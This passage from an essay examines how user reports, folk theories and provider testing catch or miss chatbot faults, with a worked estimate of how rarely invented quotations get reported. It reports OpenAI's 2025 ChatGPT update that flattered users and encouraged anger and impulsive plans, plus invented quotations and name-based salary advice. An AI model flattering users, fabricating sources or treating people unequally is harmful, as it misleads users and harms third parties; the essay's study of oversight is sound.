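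The following spring, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for roughly six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so people described very different symptoms. Even users who described their own experience accurately could not have worked out from it that there were three causes.

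User feedback can also mislead developers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automatic tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, which probably made the flattery worse. Within days of the full release, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended and withdrew the update.

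Experts noticed something here that satisfied users did not. People who enjoy an answer have little reason to report it, and if they click thumbs-up, they may help train the next model to give more answers like it.

### From 2,000 faults to one report

Few of the faults in a chatbot's answers might reach its provider through user reports. If a million users each read 20 answers a day, and one answer in 10,000 contains a particular fault, such as an invented quotation, users would encounter 2,000 of these faults a day. If they recognise 1 per cent of them and report 5 per cent of those they recognise, the provider would receive an average of one report a day. All the inputs are assumptions, and the recognition and reporting rates in particular could be far from the real ones.

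- Answers per day: 1,000,000 × 20 = 20,000,000
- Faults per day: 20,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2,000
- Faults recognised: 2,000 × 0.01 = 20
- Reports: 20 × 0.05 = 1

Users questioned an answer in 28.7 per cent of replies, while the recognition rate was 1 per cent. These rates can differ because people can question a correct answer or miss a false one, and an invented quotation usually looks like a real one.

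A wrong theory can lower recognition in two ways. The 1 per cent recognition rate follows if two readers in 100 try to find the quotation and half of them conclude from their failure that the chatbot made it up. People who think the chatbot copies from a database have less reason to search, and if they find nothing, they may assume they searched badly, since they believe the quotation must exist. If one in 100 of them searches and a fifth of those draw the right conclusion, the recognition rate falls to 0.2 per cent. If all users held this theory, they would send one report every five days.

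In the Searchlight poll, 45 per cent chose the database explanation. If the same share of the chatbot's users recognised 0.2 per cent of the faults and the rest recognised 1 per cent, the average would be 0.64 per cent, and the provider would get about nine reports a fortnight instead of 14. That loss is smaller than the loss from people who recognise a fault and never report it. If 10 per cent of the people who recognise a fault reported it, instead of 5 per cent, the provider would get about 18 reports a fortnight, even if nobody's theory improved.

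False alarms make the few true reports harder to find. If users wrongly reported one good answer in 100,000, the provider would get about 200 mistaken reports a day along with the one true report. Wrong theories can add to the false alarms, as when people mistake a familiar setting for a new form of training.

Providers could also look for complaints in conversations, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did. If half of the people who recognised a fault objected in the chat, the provider could find ten objections a day instead of one report. But it would have to search conversations that many users would rather keep private.

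Even if everyone recognised every fault they met, a single user would still miss some things. At the assumed rate, a person meets this fault once in 500 days on average. Over a year, nearly half of all users would never see it, and only about one in six would see it more than once. Someone who did see it could not tell whether it was an isolated error or one of 2,000 that day.

Faults that show up only when answers are compared are even harder for users to see. A chatbot might advise one applicant to ask for a salary of $60,000 and another, with the same qualifications but a different name, to ask for $66,000. Both answers look reasonable, so each applicant could check their own carefully and find nothing wrong. Only someone with many answers to compare, such as the provider, a researcher or an organised group of users, could detect the difference.

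### Should people have better theories?

One view is that companies and schools should correct wrong folk theories. The calculation supports this, since people who expect invented quotations recognise more of them, and their reports benefit everyone. Some corrections also take only a sentence, such as explaining that a chatbot's "yes, I'm sure" is not evidence that it is right, or that deleting a chat does not delete a saved note.

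However, better knowledge does not reliably lead to better judgment, as the Estonian students' results suggest. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that better design alone can easily correct people's mistaken mental models. These objections apply most to general lessons on how AI works. The French pupils who practised judging answers did become more discerning. There is a stronger case for teaching a few beliefs that change what people check than for teaching everyone about tokens.

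### Is a useful theory good enough?

A second view uses Kempton's standard that a theory is good enough if it serves the user's purpose. Drivers, for example, don't need to understand fuel injection. A patient who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine but always checks the leaflet is safer than an engineer who understands language models and checks nothing. The Twitter users found a real fault even though they were guessing about ties. Learning how each new product works would also take everybody a lot of time, and much of what they learned would soon be out of date.

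This argument is weaker for data storage, where people may never see the results of a wrong belief. It also assumes that a theory only has to serve the user's own purposes, but oversight often protects other people, such as the applicant who got the lower salary figure or the doctor named in a patient's chat. A theory can work well for the person who holds it and still leave such harms unnoticed. The early users of OpenAI's flattering update were satisfied with it, but that did not make it safe for someone in a crisis.

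### Should providers and regulators carry the burden?

Others hold that providers and regulators should be responsible, because users cannot see the data flows. Only the provider has the logs, knows what it trained on and can count how often a fault occurs across millions of answers. It also profits from the product, while users who check it are unpaid. After releasing an update that flattered users, OpenAI accepted part of this argument, writing that interpreting feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could require proper privacy controls and forbid dark patterns, which would protect even people whose theories never improve.

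But providers also miss problems, and Twitter, OpenAI and Anthropic have all run tests that failed to show a problem their users later met. A company may also prefer not to look for a fault that would be expensive to fix, and a regulator that hears nothing from the public has to rely largely on what companies disclose. Deng and colleagues therefore want users to be able to act independently of companies, and call for legal protection for users and outside experts who audit AI systems. Even if providers bear most of the responsibility, users remain an important source of evidence about how a product behaves in their lives.

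The law does not yet give home users much of a role in overseeing AI. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but by trained people whom the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns to the task. A hospital with a high-risk diagnostic system, for example, would have to choose staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. This duty does not give the patient an oversight role, nor does it provide an overseer for someone who asks a general chatbot about the same symptoms at home.
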